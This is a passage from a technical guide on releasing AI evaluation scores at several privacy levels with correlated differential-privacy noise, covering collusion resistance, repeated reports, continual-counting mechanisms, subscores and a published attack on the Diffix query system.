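1. The developer made the customers' figure by adding noise to the regulator's, and the public's by adding noise to the customers'. It drew that noise without looking at the score.
2. The regulator could do the same. It knows the noise levels, so it could add random noise to its own 62.6% and produce an imitation customers' figure and an imitation public one.
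3. Whatever the true score is, the imitations are related to the regulator's figure by exactly the same probabilities as the real ones.
4. Any method of estimating the score from the three real figures would therefore work equally well, on average, with the regulator's figure and two imitations. The regulator can make imitations alone, so the other members have given it nothing useful.

Wang and colleagues use this argument to prove their general result, which also covers coalitions without the regulator. They start from the most accurate figure that any member holds, generate every rougher figure from it, and discard those that no member has. A customer and a journalist together therefore learn no more than the customer alone. The proof works for any noise distribution, but all the figures must describe the same score, so it does not cover members who hold results from different tests.

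In symbols, let s be the true score and r, c and p the regulator's, customers' and public's figures. Then

Pr(r, c, p | s) = Pr(r | s) × Pr(c | r) × Pr(p | c).

Only the first factor depends on the score. Suppose the coalition wants to know whether the model scored 62% or 65%. A regulator's figure of 62.6% is about 15 times as likely if the true score is 62% as if it is 65%. The customers' figure of 58.7% is 3.9 points lower, but a drop of that size is equally likely at either score, so the ratio stays at 15. If the developer had drawn the customers' noise independently, that figure would have been about five times as likely at 62% as at 65%, and the coalition's ratio would have risen to about 74.

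Averaging the two figures doesn't help either. If the coalition puts weight w on the customers' figure and the rest on the regulator's, the variance of the result is 1 + 8w². This is smallest when w is zero, so the coalition does best when it ignores the customers' figure.

The proof still holds if the developer releases the public figure first and reuses the exact score to produce the more accurate ones, because the weighted averages give the figures the same joint distribution as a chain that starts with the regulator's figure.

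### Two definitions of collusion resistance

Wang and colleagues define collusion resistance in two ways. The weaker definition requires that a coalition's joint privacy loss not exceed the largest ε that the developer assigned to any member. The stronger one requires that the coalition's joint output be post-processing of one member's figure, with the same processing for both adjacent datasets. Otherwise, the processing could depend on whether the model solved a task, which would reveal the outcome.

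The definitions differ because a figure's real privacy loss can be lower than its stated loss. Suppose a developer gives two agencies figures with a stated loss of at most ε = 1 for each task. It uses twice the noise it needs, so the real loss is 0.5 each, but it draws the noise separately for each agency. The agencies' joint loss is at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which satisfies the weaker definition. But if they average their figures, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 1.4 points to 1, a gain from collusion that the stronger definition rules out. A developer that rounds up its privacy losses out of caution could make this mistake without noticing.

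The stronger definition also works for every measure of privacy loss that post-processing cannot increase. The example uses Gaussian noise, which has no finite ε, so the weaker definition doesn't apply to it as written. The Gaussian chain meets the stronger definition, so the error rates for a single recipient also apply to coalitions. At a 5% risk of a false claim, a thousand customers working with the entire public would detect that a score was 65% rather than 62% only 26% of the time, the same as one customer alone.

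Collusion resistance is easy to achieve if accuracy doesn't matter, since the developer could give everyone the public figure. Andersson and colleagues therefore include accuracy in their definition of a lossless release. Each figure must have the same distribution as if the developer had released it alone, and the most accurate figure must be enough to determine the probabilities of all the others.

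### Where the idea came from

Early work on this problem concerned whole datasets rather than single statistics. In *Optimal Random Perturbation at Multiple Privacy Levels*, Xiao, Tao and Chen (2009) considered a data holder that wants to give a government agency a fairly accurate copy of some records and an unknown organisation a much less accurate one. The data holder keeps each sensitive value with a set probability and otherwise replaces it with a random one.

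In their example, Alice's copy keeps a patient's true diagnosis 40% of the time and Bob's 20%. There are 1,000 possible diagnoses, and both copies list HIV. If every diagnosis was equally likely beforehand, Alice alone would be about 40% sure that the patient has HIV, and Bob about 20% sure. If the data holder made the copies independently, together they would be more than 99% sure, because random replacements would almost never match.

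Xiao and colleagues solved this by making Bob's copy from Alice's. For each record, the data holder tosses a coin and either passes on Alice's value or replaces it with a random one. Bob's copy still keeps the true diagnosis 20% of the time, but Alice now learns nothing new from it. Xiao and colleagues proved that a coalition's belief in any statement about a record is the same whether it uses all its copies or only the best one.

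They did not use differential privacy because they thought it couldn't meet their goal. Earlier work had shown that two differentially private releases together have a strictly weaker guarantee than either alone. That is true of independent releases, but a year later Gupte and Sundararajan showed that correlated noise avoids the problem for counts. Their example was a health agency that gives government executives an accurate count of flu cases and publishes a rougher one on the internet.

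By their collusion lemma, a coalition can reconstruct no more about the database than the member with the least private result could alone. This holds because anyone can work out the steps that lead from one privacy level to the next, so the other results reveal at most the random draws made in those steps, which do not depend on the data. In the example, the regulator and a customer who pooled their results would learn that the developer added −3.9 points of noise to make the customers' figure, but that noise contains no information about the model.

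Gupte and Sundararajan expected data holders to forbid recipients from sharing results, for instance through non-disclosure agreements. Correlated noise was a second safeguard in case recipients shared them anyway.

*Enabling Multi-level Trust in Privacy Preserving Data Mining* (2011) develops the same idea for Gaussian noise. It correlates the noise across copies to prevent a "diversity attack", in which someone combines several noisy copies to reconstruct the data more accurately than the owner allows. Xiao and colleagues had dismissed a 2008 version of this work because it offered no provable protection for individuals and because simple denoising methods can defeat Gaussian noise. The denoising objection doesn't apply to the example, because denoising exploits patterns across many values and the example has only a single score.

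### Independent noise, and a mistake that looks nested

The simplest alternative to a chain is to draw separate noise for each recipient. Nine customers could then match the regulator's precision by averaging their figures, and a larger group could exceed it.

Customers can still learn more by pooling their figures if each recipient's figure is the regulator's plus a separate draw of noise, with variance 8 for a customer and 35 for the public. Each figure has the right precision and is post-processing of the regulator's, but customers can average away the noise they don't share.

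The table shows the standard deviation of the noise in each coalition's best estimate, in percentage points.

| Coalition | Independent noise | Separate noise added to the regulator's figure | Correct chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator and one customer | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| One customer and the public figure | 2.68 | 2.74 | 3 |
| Nine customers | 1 | 1.37 | 3 |
| Twenty customers | 0.67 | 1.18 | 3 |

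With separate noise, twenty customers who pool their results get nearly as good an estimate as the regulator. Their joint ρ is about 0.089, more than six times the 0.0139 on each customer's label. The developer has to check coalitions that exclude the regulator, because it could easily miss this problem if it checked only that coalitions including the regulator gain nothing and that no coalition can reduce the noise below 1 point.

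To avoid the mistake, the developer should follow two rules:

- **Give everyone in a tier the same figure.** Twenty customers who all hold 58.7% have nothing to average.
- **Build each tier from the one directly above it.** If the public figure comes from the regulator's instead of the customers', a customer and a journalist can reduce the customer's noise from 3 points to 2.74. (A tier that the developer adds later needs the figures on both sides of it.)

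In the example, the first rule provides most of the protection against collusion. If the developer gave each tier one shared figure but drew the three tiers' noise independently, all recipients together could reduce the noise only from 1 point to 0.94. If it gave each of a thousand customers an independent figure, their average would have less than 0.1 points of noise, and they could identify the exact count of 124 tasks about 99% of the time. A public website could cause a similar leak if it drew new noise for each page load, since averaging the figures from 36 visits would match the regulator's precision.

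The second rule matters more when there are many tiers with similar amounts of noise. Without it, twenty tiers with about 3 points of noise each would leak about as much as twenty customers with independent figures. Following the rule doesn't make any tier less accurate, so the developer has no reason to skip it.

### Checking the release code

A developer can find these mistakes by running its code many times on an invented score and calculating the covariance of each pair of figures, which is the average product of their errors. Andersson and colleagues showed that in a correct Gaussian release, this covariance equals the variance of the more accurate figure.

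| Pair of figures | Independent noise | Separate noise added to the regulator's figure | Correct chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's and a customer's | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two customers' | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| A customer's and the public's | 0 | 1 | 9 |

With 100,000 runs, the estimates should fall within about 0.2 of these values, which is close enough to tell the designs apart. The developer should also check that the variances are 1, 9 and 36 and that the errors average zero. These checks are enough for Gaussian noise, but Laplace noise needs a more thorough test because two sets of Laplace figures can have the same covariances and still differ in other ways. The test should never use the real score, since anyone who obtained the output could average out the noise.

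Xiao and colleagues ran a more demanding test of their method. Their proof assumes truly random numbers, but computers normally use pseudo-random ones, so they simulated ten billion releases to three recipients, whose copies kept the true value 30%, 10% and 50% of the time. They compared what all three could infer together with what the third, who had the most accurate copy, could infer alone. For each of four kinds of data, the two results agreed closely even in the case where they differed most.

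Another experiment measured how much recipients could learn by combining their copies of census data on 600,000 Americans, with salary as the secret. Each copy kept the true salary with a probability chosen at random, up to 50%. After about 30 independent releases, a coalition of all the recipients could recover almost every salary. With linked copies, the coalition's average chance of recovering a salary stayed around 30%, the same as from the best copy alone.

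### What the simulations say about accuracy

In newer simulations, Andersson and colleagues held the total privacy loss fixed and measured how accurate each figure could be. They compared independent Gaussian releases with linked ones at values of ρ from 0.001 to 5, repeating the experiment a million times. The independent releases had to divide the privacy loss between them, so each was noisier, and the noise grew with the number of releases. Each linked release was as accurate as if it had been the only one.

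The loss of precision is small with only three tiers. Suppose the developer in the example uses independent noise but wants the combined ρ of all three figures to stay at the regulator's 0.125. It can leave the public's noise at 6 points, but it must raise the customers' from 3 points to about 3.5 and the regulator's from 1 to about 1.06. Everyone within a tier must also still receive the same figure.

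Wang and colleagues simulated counts for up to 20 tiers, with privacy levels either evenly spaced or chosen at random. They averaged the random-level results over 500 runs. Their chain was much more accurate than splitting the privacy budget and averaging the releases. With Laplace noise and 20 evenly spaced tiers, splitting would give the best tier about 4.5 times the chain's typical error.

These results mostly confirm what the formulas already imply, so they are better evidence that the software works than that the theory is right. None of the experiments involved real recipients trading figures or used results from an AI evaluation.

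### When the best figure leaks

Xiao and colleagues write that the best way to discourage collusion is to make it useless. A chain makes it useless only to the best-informed member. The regulator has no reason to ask for a customer's figure, but a customer still has a motive to ask for, buy or steal the regulator's, and the chain can't prevent that.

If the regulator's figure reaches the press, everyone has the regulator's precision, and the two rougher tiers no longer protect anything. The chain still guarantees that the total ρ for a task's outcome stays at 0.125, however many other figures leak. Andersson and colleagues apply the same limit to hacking. An attacker who breaks into several recipients' systems learns no more about the score than the most accurate stolen figure reveals.

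*DProvDB* (2023), a paper on a database system that serves several analysts at different privacy levels, concludes that assuming a limit on how many analysts are malicious does not improve the worst-case guarantee. Even a small coalition could include the analyst with the most accurate answers. The system can allow a larger total privacy loss if it knows which analysts cannot collude with each other, but a developer will rarely know this about its customers. For a single score, a chain protects against a coalition of all recipients without making any figure less accurate, so a developer gains nothing by assuming a smaller coalition.

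The developer should therefore choose the regulator's noise on the assumption that the figure may become public, and share the figure with as few bodies as possible. If ten agencies held it and each independently had a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 18%. If publication at that precision would cause serious harm, the developer needs to add more noise to the top tier or restrict who can see the figure, because extra noise in the lower tiers won't help.

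## Reporting again after a re-test

A chain protects one score, but developers test again whenever they update a model or release a new one. Each new score needs its own figures for the regulator, customers and the public. The coalition proof covers only one score at a time, so it does not cover a customer who combines its March and June figures. Koufogiannis and colleagues make the same distinction between their setting, where the privacy level changes for fixed data, and a series of reports, where new data arrive at a fixed privacy level.

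### Three kinds of re-test

| What the developer tests | What is new | What it should issue |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same tasks | Only random variation between runs | The old figures again |
| Updated model, same tasks | Some outcomes, while most carry over | New figures, counting the loss for every repeated task |
| New model, new tasks | Every outcome | New figures from a separate chain |

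When the developer tests the same model on the same tasks again, the score may move by a few tasks because a model's answers vary from run to run. Recipients would learn little about the model from new figures, but the figures would help them average away the noise. *Adaptive Privacy of Sequential Data Releases Under Collusion* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) stud

ies recipients who request data one after another and may share it. The paper shows that if a second recipient asks for the same thing as the first, with the same privacy limit, the best second release is a copy of the first.

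Corrections are an exception. If the developer finds that it marked three tasks wrongly, it can shift every old figure by 1.5 points. Recipients then learn the exact size of the correction but nothing else about the score.

An updated model is harder to handle. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same simulated attack on a company network. The earlier version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A model usually keeps most of its abilities after an update, so reports on the two versions partly describe the same facts.

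When a new model is tested on new tasks, each task appears in only one report, so the privacy loss for a task doesn't grow with the number of reports.

### Fresh noise and reused noise

Suppose the developer updates its model, the score stays at 62%, and the developer draws fresh noise for each report. Averaging n public figures reduces the noise from 6 points to 6/√n. The average of four public figures is therefore as precise as one customer figure (3 points of noise), and the average of 36 is as precise as one regulator figure (1 point). Composition gives the same equivalences. The public's ρ for one task is 0.00347 per report, which adds up to the customer's 0.0139 after four reports and the regulator's 0.125 after 36. The public would need nine years of quarterly reports, or about eight months of weekly ones, to match the precision of the regulator's first figure.

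The developer could instead draw the noise once and reuse it in every report. If the score doesn't change, the reported figures don't either, so averaging them doesn't reduce the noise. But if the score rises from 62% to 70%, the regulator's figure goes from 62.6% to 70.6%, the customers' from 58.7% to 66.7% and the public's from 58.0% to 66.0%. Everyone sees a rise of exactly 8 points, or 16 tasks, so the tiers no longer differ in what they reveal about the change. Taylor and colleagues warn that two releases can reveal far more together than the sum of what each reveals alone, and reused noise is an extreme example.

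Reused noise can also expose old scores much later. If a future model solved all 200 tasks, the public figure would be 96.0%. Anyone who heard that the model had a perfect score could work out that the noise in the public figures was −4.0 points, and then recover the earlier scores of 62% and 70% exactly.

The developer should therefore reissue old figures when the model hasn't changed and draw fresh noise when it has. It must not base this choice on whether the score changed. If it reissued the old figures after an update only when the score was the same, recipients who saw those figures again would learn that the score hadn't changed at all.

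### What coalitions can still not do

A coalition still learns no more than its best-informed member if the developer builds a separate chain for each report, every recipient stays in one tier, and everyone receives every report. This is because that member could use its own figures to simulate the rougher ones in every report.

However, that member still learns more with each report. After four reports of an unchanged score, the best estimates have noise of 0.5 points for the regulator, 1.5 for customers and 3 for the public. Recipients can therefore gain by waiting for more reports, even though the chain stops them from gaining by pooling their reports.

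The guarantee weakens when the recipients change between reports. Suppose one customer cancels its contract after the March report and another signs up in time for June. If the score hasn't changed, each has a figure with 3 points of noise, but by combining their figures they can reduce the noise to 2.1 points. They still know no more than a customer who received both reports. The weaker guarantee is that a coalition learns no more than a single recipient who had belonged to its most precise tier throughout.

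Recipients in different tiers can also gain by combining their figures. Suppose a state agency receives the regulator's figure in March and then loses its access, while a customer receives the customer figures in March and June. Alone, the agency can't estimate the change between the two reports, and the customer can estimate it with noise of 4.2 points. If they replace the customer's March figure with the agency's, the noise falls to 3.2 points.

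The developer can easily accommodate a late arrival by giving the new customer the archived customer figures. That customer then has the same information as the others, and the tier's total loss does not increase. Promoting a recipient to a more precise tier is also easy for any single report. Andersson and colleagues give the example of an outside consultant who later joins the company and gets a more accurate release. If the developer gives the promoted recipient the existing regulator figure, the recipient's old figure adds no information to it.

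Departures and demotions have no such remedy, because the developer can't take a figure back. The developer should therefore record which figure each recipient holds for each report, instead of relying on the recipient's current tier. A coalition's loss is then the sum, over all reports, of the ρ of the most precise figure that any member holds. For the agency and the customer, this is 0.125 for March plus 0.0139 for June, or about 0.139.

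### Running totals and the binary tree

Researchers have studied repeated releases since 2010, when *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (Dwork, Naor and colleagues) described a website where people checked whether they had symptoms of H1N1 flu. Health officials would want an up-to-date count at every moment, but the counts together should hide whether any one person had used the site. Under continual observation, differential privacy applies to the whole series of counts instead of to a single output.

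A capability report can take this form too. The developer could report how many of its 200 tasks at least one of its models has solved so far. Each task enters the total once, in the first report after a model solves it. Two series are adjacent if they differ only in whether a model ever solved one particular task.

Suppose the developer plans eight reports and wants the regulator's total ρ for each task to stay at 0.125. It has two obvious options. It could add fresh noise to each total, but a task solved in the first report affects all eight totals, so each needs 2.8 points of noise. Or it could add 1 point of noise to the percentage of the 200 tasks newly solved in each report, and sum the results. The noise in the total then grows from 1 point in the first report to 2.8 in the eighth.

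The binary tree mechanism is a compromise between these methods. The developer groups the eight reports into blocks of one, two, four and eight. It adds noise once to the number of newly solved tasks in each block, then calculates each total by adding the noisy counts from as few blocks as possible. *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (2021) gives the noise for the Gaussian version. With T reports, where T is a power of two, each task belongs to log₂T + 1 blocks, so each block's noise must have log₂T + 1 times the usual variance. With eight reports, the variance is four times the usual, which gives a standard deviation of 2 points.

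| Report | Blocks in the tree's total | Tree | Fresh noise on each total | Sum of noisy new results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1–2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1–2 and 3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1–4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1–4 and 5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1–4 and 5–6 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 1–4, 5–6 and 7 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 1–8 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The tree is a poor choice for a series this short. Summing the noisy new results is more accurate in most reports, and its largest error is smaller. Summing is still better with 16 reports, and the tree becomes better only at around 32. With 1,024 reports, the tree's noise never exceeds about 10.5 points, while the sum's noise reaches 32 points by the last report.

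For long series, no method can do fundamentally better than the binary tree mechanism. In *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026) proved that the expected size of the largest error in a series of n reports must grow at least as fast as (log n)^1.5 if the definition of differential privacy allows a small δ, and as (log n)² if it doesn't. The tree achieves both rates. The result holds even if the developer knows all the data before publishing the first report. Better constants are still possible, however, and they matter more than growth rates when there are only eight reports.

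### Factorization mechanisms

Factorization mechanisms improve those constants. Write the new results from each report as a list x, and the totals as Ax, where A is a table of ones and zeros that tells which results go into which total. The developer splits A into two matrices, A = LR, and publishes

L(Rx + z) = Ax + Lz,

where z is a list of independent noise draws. R turns the results into building blocks, the developer adds noise to those, and L assembles the totals. The methods in the table are all special cases. If R leaves the results as they are, L sums the noisy results. If R computes the totals, L has nothing left to do. In the tree, R computes the block sums.

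Fichtenberger, Henzinger and Upadhyay (2022) showed that such a split works for reports issued one at a time if the matrices are lower-triangular, so that no report depends on later data. They also gave an explicit split for running totals, in which L and R both equal the square root of A. Each report's noise is then a fresh draw plus half of the previous draw, three-eighths of the one before that, and so on with shrinking weights, which is a compromise between fresh and reused noise. For the regulator in the example, the noise is 1.3 points in the first report and rises to only 1.7 in the eighth.

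A developer can offer such a series at several levels of precision. Andersson and colleagues proved that this is possible under the following conditions:

- The developer fixes the query matrix A in advance.
- It makes the split into L and R public and uses the same split for every tier.
- The noise comes from a family that allows a chain, such as Gaussian or Laplace noise.
- For a fully lossless release, L must have a left-inverse, so that a recipient can work back from the totals to the noisy building blocks. Otherwise the release is only weakly lossless.

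The square-root split meets the last condition. The full tree for eight reports doesn't, because it has 15 blocks but only eight totals. However, the totals use only eight of those blocks, and if the developer drops the other seven, L becomes invertible.

The developer runs the usual three-tier chain on each draw in z. The customers' series has three times the regulator's noise, or 3.9 to 5.2 points, and the public's has six times, or 7.9 to 10.3. Over the whole year, the ρ for each task stays at 0.125 for the regulator, 0.0139 for customers and 0.0035 for the public. A coalition learns no more than someone who received the complete series for the most precise tier among its members.

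Fixing A in advance restricts the developer, who must decide at the start which totals to publish and the largest number of reports it might need. Overestimating that number adds little noise. Planning for 16 reports instead of eight increases the square-root method's noise by only about 6%. But if a regulator asks in June for separate totals for virology and chemistry, the query matrix changes and the guarantee does not cover the new figures.

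### One report, or a task's whole history?

All this assumes that a task counts only once. If the developer publishes each model's ordinary score, task 57 may affect every report. Event-level privacy would hide the task's outcome in only one of them. Dwork and colleagues contrast it with user-level privacy, which hides everything one person did on a website. Here, user-level privacy would hide a task's outcomes in all the reports.

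Event-level adjacency, the weaker option, is popular because it needs less noise. *Differentially Private Runtime Monitoring* (2026), which applies differential privacy to software that monitors a running system, uses it for this reason. Dong, Luo and Yi write in *Continual Observation under User-level Differential Privacy* that the first mechanisms for user-level privacy over time had weak accuracy guarantees.

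Event-level protection is misleading for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker wants to know whether the developer's models can do task 57 and is unlikely to care whether one did it in March or in June. If the developer reports on eight versions of a model, and all eight have the same result on the task, the regulator's loss for that fact is 8 × 0.125 = 1. A regulator that knew every other outcome could then guess this result correctly 76% of the time, compared with 60% after one report.

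Correlated noise can't fix this, because if a task may switch between solved and failed in any pattern, no correlated Gaussian noise protects better than fresh draws at the same accuracy. The developer can instead add more noise or limit how often it uses each task. If it retires every task after two reports, the loss never exceeds 0.25 and the chance of a correct guess never exceeds 64%. However, consecutive scores then share only some of their tasks, so they are harder to compare.

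The same question arises when the same people take part in several human trials. *Matrix Factorization for Practical Continual Mean Estimation Under User-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) adapts factorization mechanisms to estimate averages when one person contributes many observations. Its method withholds some of those observations until the data meet a diversity condition.

### Timing and feedback

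A developer might also want to hide that it ran a test at all, perhaps because the model was still secret. Ordinary adjacency doesn't allow for this, since an extra test would push every later result back by one place. In *Edit-Neighboring Data Streams and Privacy under Continual Observation*, Andersson, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) proved that if the noise doesn't depend on the data, hiding such a shift requires an error that grows at least roughly with the cube root of the series' length, which rules out good accuracy from standard factorization mechanisms. They also built a counter that avoids this limit. In a simulation with 10,000 steps, two standard counters needed three and nine times as much error to limit a simple attack to the same success rate.

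An easier option for a developer with a few reports a year is to publish on fixed dates and treat the dates as public, so that only the results need protection.

Feedback is harder to avoid, because a regulator that receives 62.6% may ask for changes, and the next model's score will then depend partly on the noise in the last report. Some privacy proofs assume that the data do not depend on earlier outputs. In *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Differential Privacy under Continual Observation*, Bun, Gaboardi and Wagaman (2026) constructed a problem that an algorithm can solve privately and accurately over a very long series of steps if the data are fixed in advance. If the data can depend on earlier outputs, every algorithm with a reasonable privacy guarantee becomes inaccurate after a constant number of steps.

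Bun and colleagues also describe an algorithm that publishes a random string and reveals the whole dataset if the next input matches it. A match would almost never happen by chance, but anyone who controls the next input can copy the string. The problem they constructed is artificial, and fresh Gaussian noise does not have this weakness, because its ρ values add up even when later tests depend on earlier figures. A developer that uses a more complicated method should check that the method's proof covers adaptive data.

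Developers may also run several series at once, such as one for biology tests and one for cyber tests. Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan worked out composition rules for long-running systems whose updates and queries arrive in any order in *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms*. Their framework covers event-level and user-level privacy.

### When scores jump

Recent cyber results changed too much between models for this noise to hide the difference. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the institute's hardest simulated network, while both Astra models solved it in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 runs out of 12. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol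 with GPT-6 Astra on other hacking tests. The last column below shows what readers would usually have seen if each score had carried 6 points of fresh noise.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change seen by the public (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's Zero Energy | 0% | 100% | 83 to 117 points |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 32 to 66 points |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 15 to 49 points |
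| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 5 to 39 points |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | −2 to 32 points |

The public would have seen most of these jumps clearly, which is good for safety because people need to hear about such changes quickly. It also means the tiers would have made little difference to the main message.

The same noise gives much weaker protection to tests with only a few runs. In a test of ten attempts, each outcome moves the score by 10 points. With 6 points of noise, a reader who knew the other nine outcomes could guess the tenth correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 52% for one task out of 200.

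Fast progress also shortens a series of reports. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's "The Last Ones" network, and AISI then built harder networks. A test that a model always passes can't measure further progress, so developers will probably replace many tests after a few reports. Few series will then reach the 32 reports at which the tree starts to help, and a query matrix fixed in January may be out of date by summer. For ordinary scores, fresh noise and a firm limit on the number of reports are more practical. The square-root method suits totals that keep their meaning for longer, such as the number of confirmed incidents in a year.

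### A budget for one year

The developer should set the limit before the year starts. A reasonable rule is that a year of public reports should reveal no more about a task than one customer figure does. At the example's noise levels, this rule allows four public reports a year.

| Tier | Noise in each report | Total ρ for a task used in all four | Noise left after averaging an unchanged score |
|---|---|---|---|
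| Regulator | 1 point | 0.5 | 0.5 points |
| Customers | 3 points | 0.056 | 1.5 points |
| Public | 6 points | 0.014 | 3 points |

If the developer expects to release eight models, it can keep the same totals by multiplying each tier's noise by √2, to 1.4, 4.2 and 8.5 points. To keep the public's total at the level of a single public figure, it would have to add 17 points of noise to each of the eight reports, which would make most of them useless.

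The developer should plan three of the four reports and keep the fourth for an unexpected release or a major update. It should also track both what each recipient learns and what someone who obtained every release so far would learn. Taylor and colleagues limit both, though they measure leakage by a different quantity. The second limit can never go down, because earlier releases stay in circulation.

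If the limit applies to each calendar year, the developer could issue four reports in December and four more in January. A rolling limit prevents this. *Personalized w-Event Privacy for Infinite Stream Estimation* (2026) studies w-event privacy, whose guarantee covers any w consecutive time steps, so a developer that counts in months could set w to 12. But older reports remain available after they leave the window, so a task that stays in use continues to lose protection. The developer should therefore retire its tasks at least once every w time steps.

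Protection for old results could also lapse on a schedule, as *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* (2024) allows in exchange for smaller errors. This is reasonable for the score of a model that nobody uses any more. It is riskier for results on individual tasks, because newer models can probably do whatever the old one could.

The privacy budget must never be a reason to delay a warning. If a new model scores 95%, up from 62%, after the fourth report has gone out, the developer should announce that the model has crossed the 65% threshold and record the extra privacy loss. It can then replace the exposed tasks before the next report.

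## Answering questions that were not fixed in advance

A chain protects one score, or a series of reports that the developer has planned, but recipients will want other statistics too. A regulator that receives the overall score may ask how the model did on biology, and a customer may care only about cyber attacks. Every further statistic from the same 200 tasks also carries information about the overall score. If the developer adds separate noise to each one, the public can end up with a better estimate of the overall score than customers have.

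### Subscores and totals

Suppose the 200 tasks cover four subjects, with 50 tasks each. The model solved 124 tasks: 36 in biology (72%), 30 in chemistry (60%), 33 in cyber (66%) and 25 in nuclear (50%). The developer publishes the overall score and all four subscores, each with its own 6 points of noise.

The overall score is the average of the four subscores, so readers can estimate it by averaging the noisy subscores. The errors partly cancel, and the noise falls from 6 points to 3, the same as in the customers' headline figure. If readers also include the public headline figure and weight each figure by its precision, the noise falls to 2.7 points. A finer breakdown is worse, because averaging 20 subscores of ten tasks each would leave only 1.3 points of noise.

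The subscores also expose individual tasks. One task moves the overall score by 0.5 points but its own subscore by 2. With 6 points of noise, the task's ρ is therefore 0.056 in the subscore, 16 times its value in the overall score.

To prevent this, the developer should decide on the whole set of statistics first, add noise to the subscores as one list, and calculate the overall score from the noisy subscores. Readers then have nothing to average, because the overall score contains no noise of its own. The chain works on the list as it does on one number. The developer adds noise with a variance of 4 to each subscore for the regulator, then adds more noise with a variance of 32 for customers, and then more with a variance of 108 for the public.

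| Tier | Noise in each subscore | Noise in the overall score | ρ for one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 2 points | 1 point | 0.5 |
| Customers | 6 points | 3 points | 0.056 |
| Public | 12 points | 6 points | 0.014 |

The coalition proof still holds, because each tier's whole list of scores is the list from the tier above plus noise. But releasing subscores makes every ρ in the table four times what it would be if the developer released only the overall score, and restoring the old values would mean doubling all the noise. The public subscores are also so rough that they would put cyber and nuclear tasks in the wrong order about 17% of the time, even though the model did 16 points better on cyber. A developer could reasonably give subscores to the regulator and customers and publish only the overall score.

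A developer that has already published a total can still add a breakdown later. Suppose the public figure is 58.0%, which contains −4.0 points of noise. The developer draws four new noise values with a standard deviation of 12 points, then shifts all four by the same amount so that their average is −4.0.

| Subject | True subscore | New draw | After the shift | Published subscore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
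| Biology | 72% | +9 | +7 | 79% |
| Chemistry | 60% | −14 | −16 | 44% |
| Cyber | 66% | +3 | +1 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 50% | −6 | −8 | 42% |

The published subscores average exactly 58%, so they show how the subjects differ without adding evidence about the overall score. For Gaussian noise, the result has the same probability distribution as if the developer had planned the breakdown from the start. The ρ for each task still rises to the value in the first table. With several tiers, the developer also has to run a chain on the shifted values, so that each tier's breakdown comes from the more accurate tier's breakdown.

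### Recipients with different statistics

The tiers so far have had a clear order, but that order disappears if recipients want precision on different subjects. Suppose a security company gets the cyber subscore with 6 points of noise and the biology subscore with 12, while a drug company gets the reverse. Neither company can imitate the other's figures by adding noise to its own, so a coalition of the two has no best-informed member.

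If the two companies pool their figures, they have both subscores, each with 6 points of noise. Either company alone could estimate the model's combined score on the 100 cyber and biology tasks with 6.7 points of noise. Together they can estimate it with 4.2 points, so both gain from pooling.

If the developer runs a separate chain for each subject, a weaker guarantee still holds, one that applies to each statistic instead of each member. The coalition knows no more about cyber than the security company did alone, and no more about biology than the drug company did alone. The developer should therefore ask whether it would accept a single recipient who holds the most accurate version of every statistic. If not, it should give all customers the same list at the same precision.

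Overlapping statistics need more care. Each task belongs to only one subject, so pooling the two companies' figures doesn't increase the loss for any task beyond that of the more precise figure. But if a third customer receives a score for "tasks with more than five steps", a long cyber task counts in two statistics with separate noise, and the losses for that task add up.

### Diffix and noise that repeats

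A developer that lets recipients ask whatever they like can't list its statistics in advance. It can use repeatable noise, which means always giving the same answer to the same question, so that asking again reveals nothing new. But researchers defeated two well-known systems that relied on this idea and let people ask a very large number of questions.

Diffix is a commercial system created by researchers at the company Aircloak and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. It sits between an analyst and a database of personal records and answers questions such as how many 37-year-old men live in a certain postcode. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2019) describes its design. For each condition in a question, Diffix adds two noise values, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first depends only on the wording of the condition. The second also depends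 on which people match the whole question. Diffix also withholds counts below a threshold that averages about four. Its creators said it needed less noise than differential privacy and could answer an unlimited number of questions.

The second noise value is vulnerable because it depends on the data. The attacker asks pairs of questions that match the same people if the target has a certain secret attribute, and groups differing by one person if not. When the groups are identical, most of the noise cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. The attacker then repeats the pair with harmless extra conditions, such as "age is not 15" in a database of adults, which change the noise but not the groups. The difference between the answers varies much more across these repeats if the groups differ, so the attacker can infer whether the target has the attribute.

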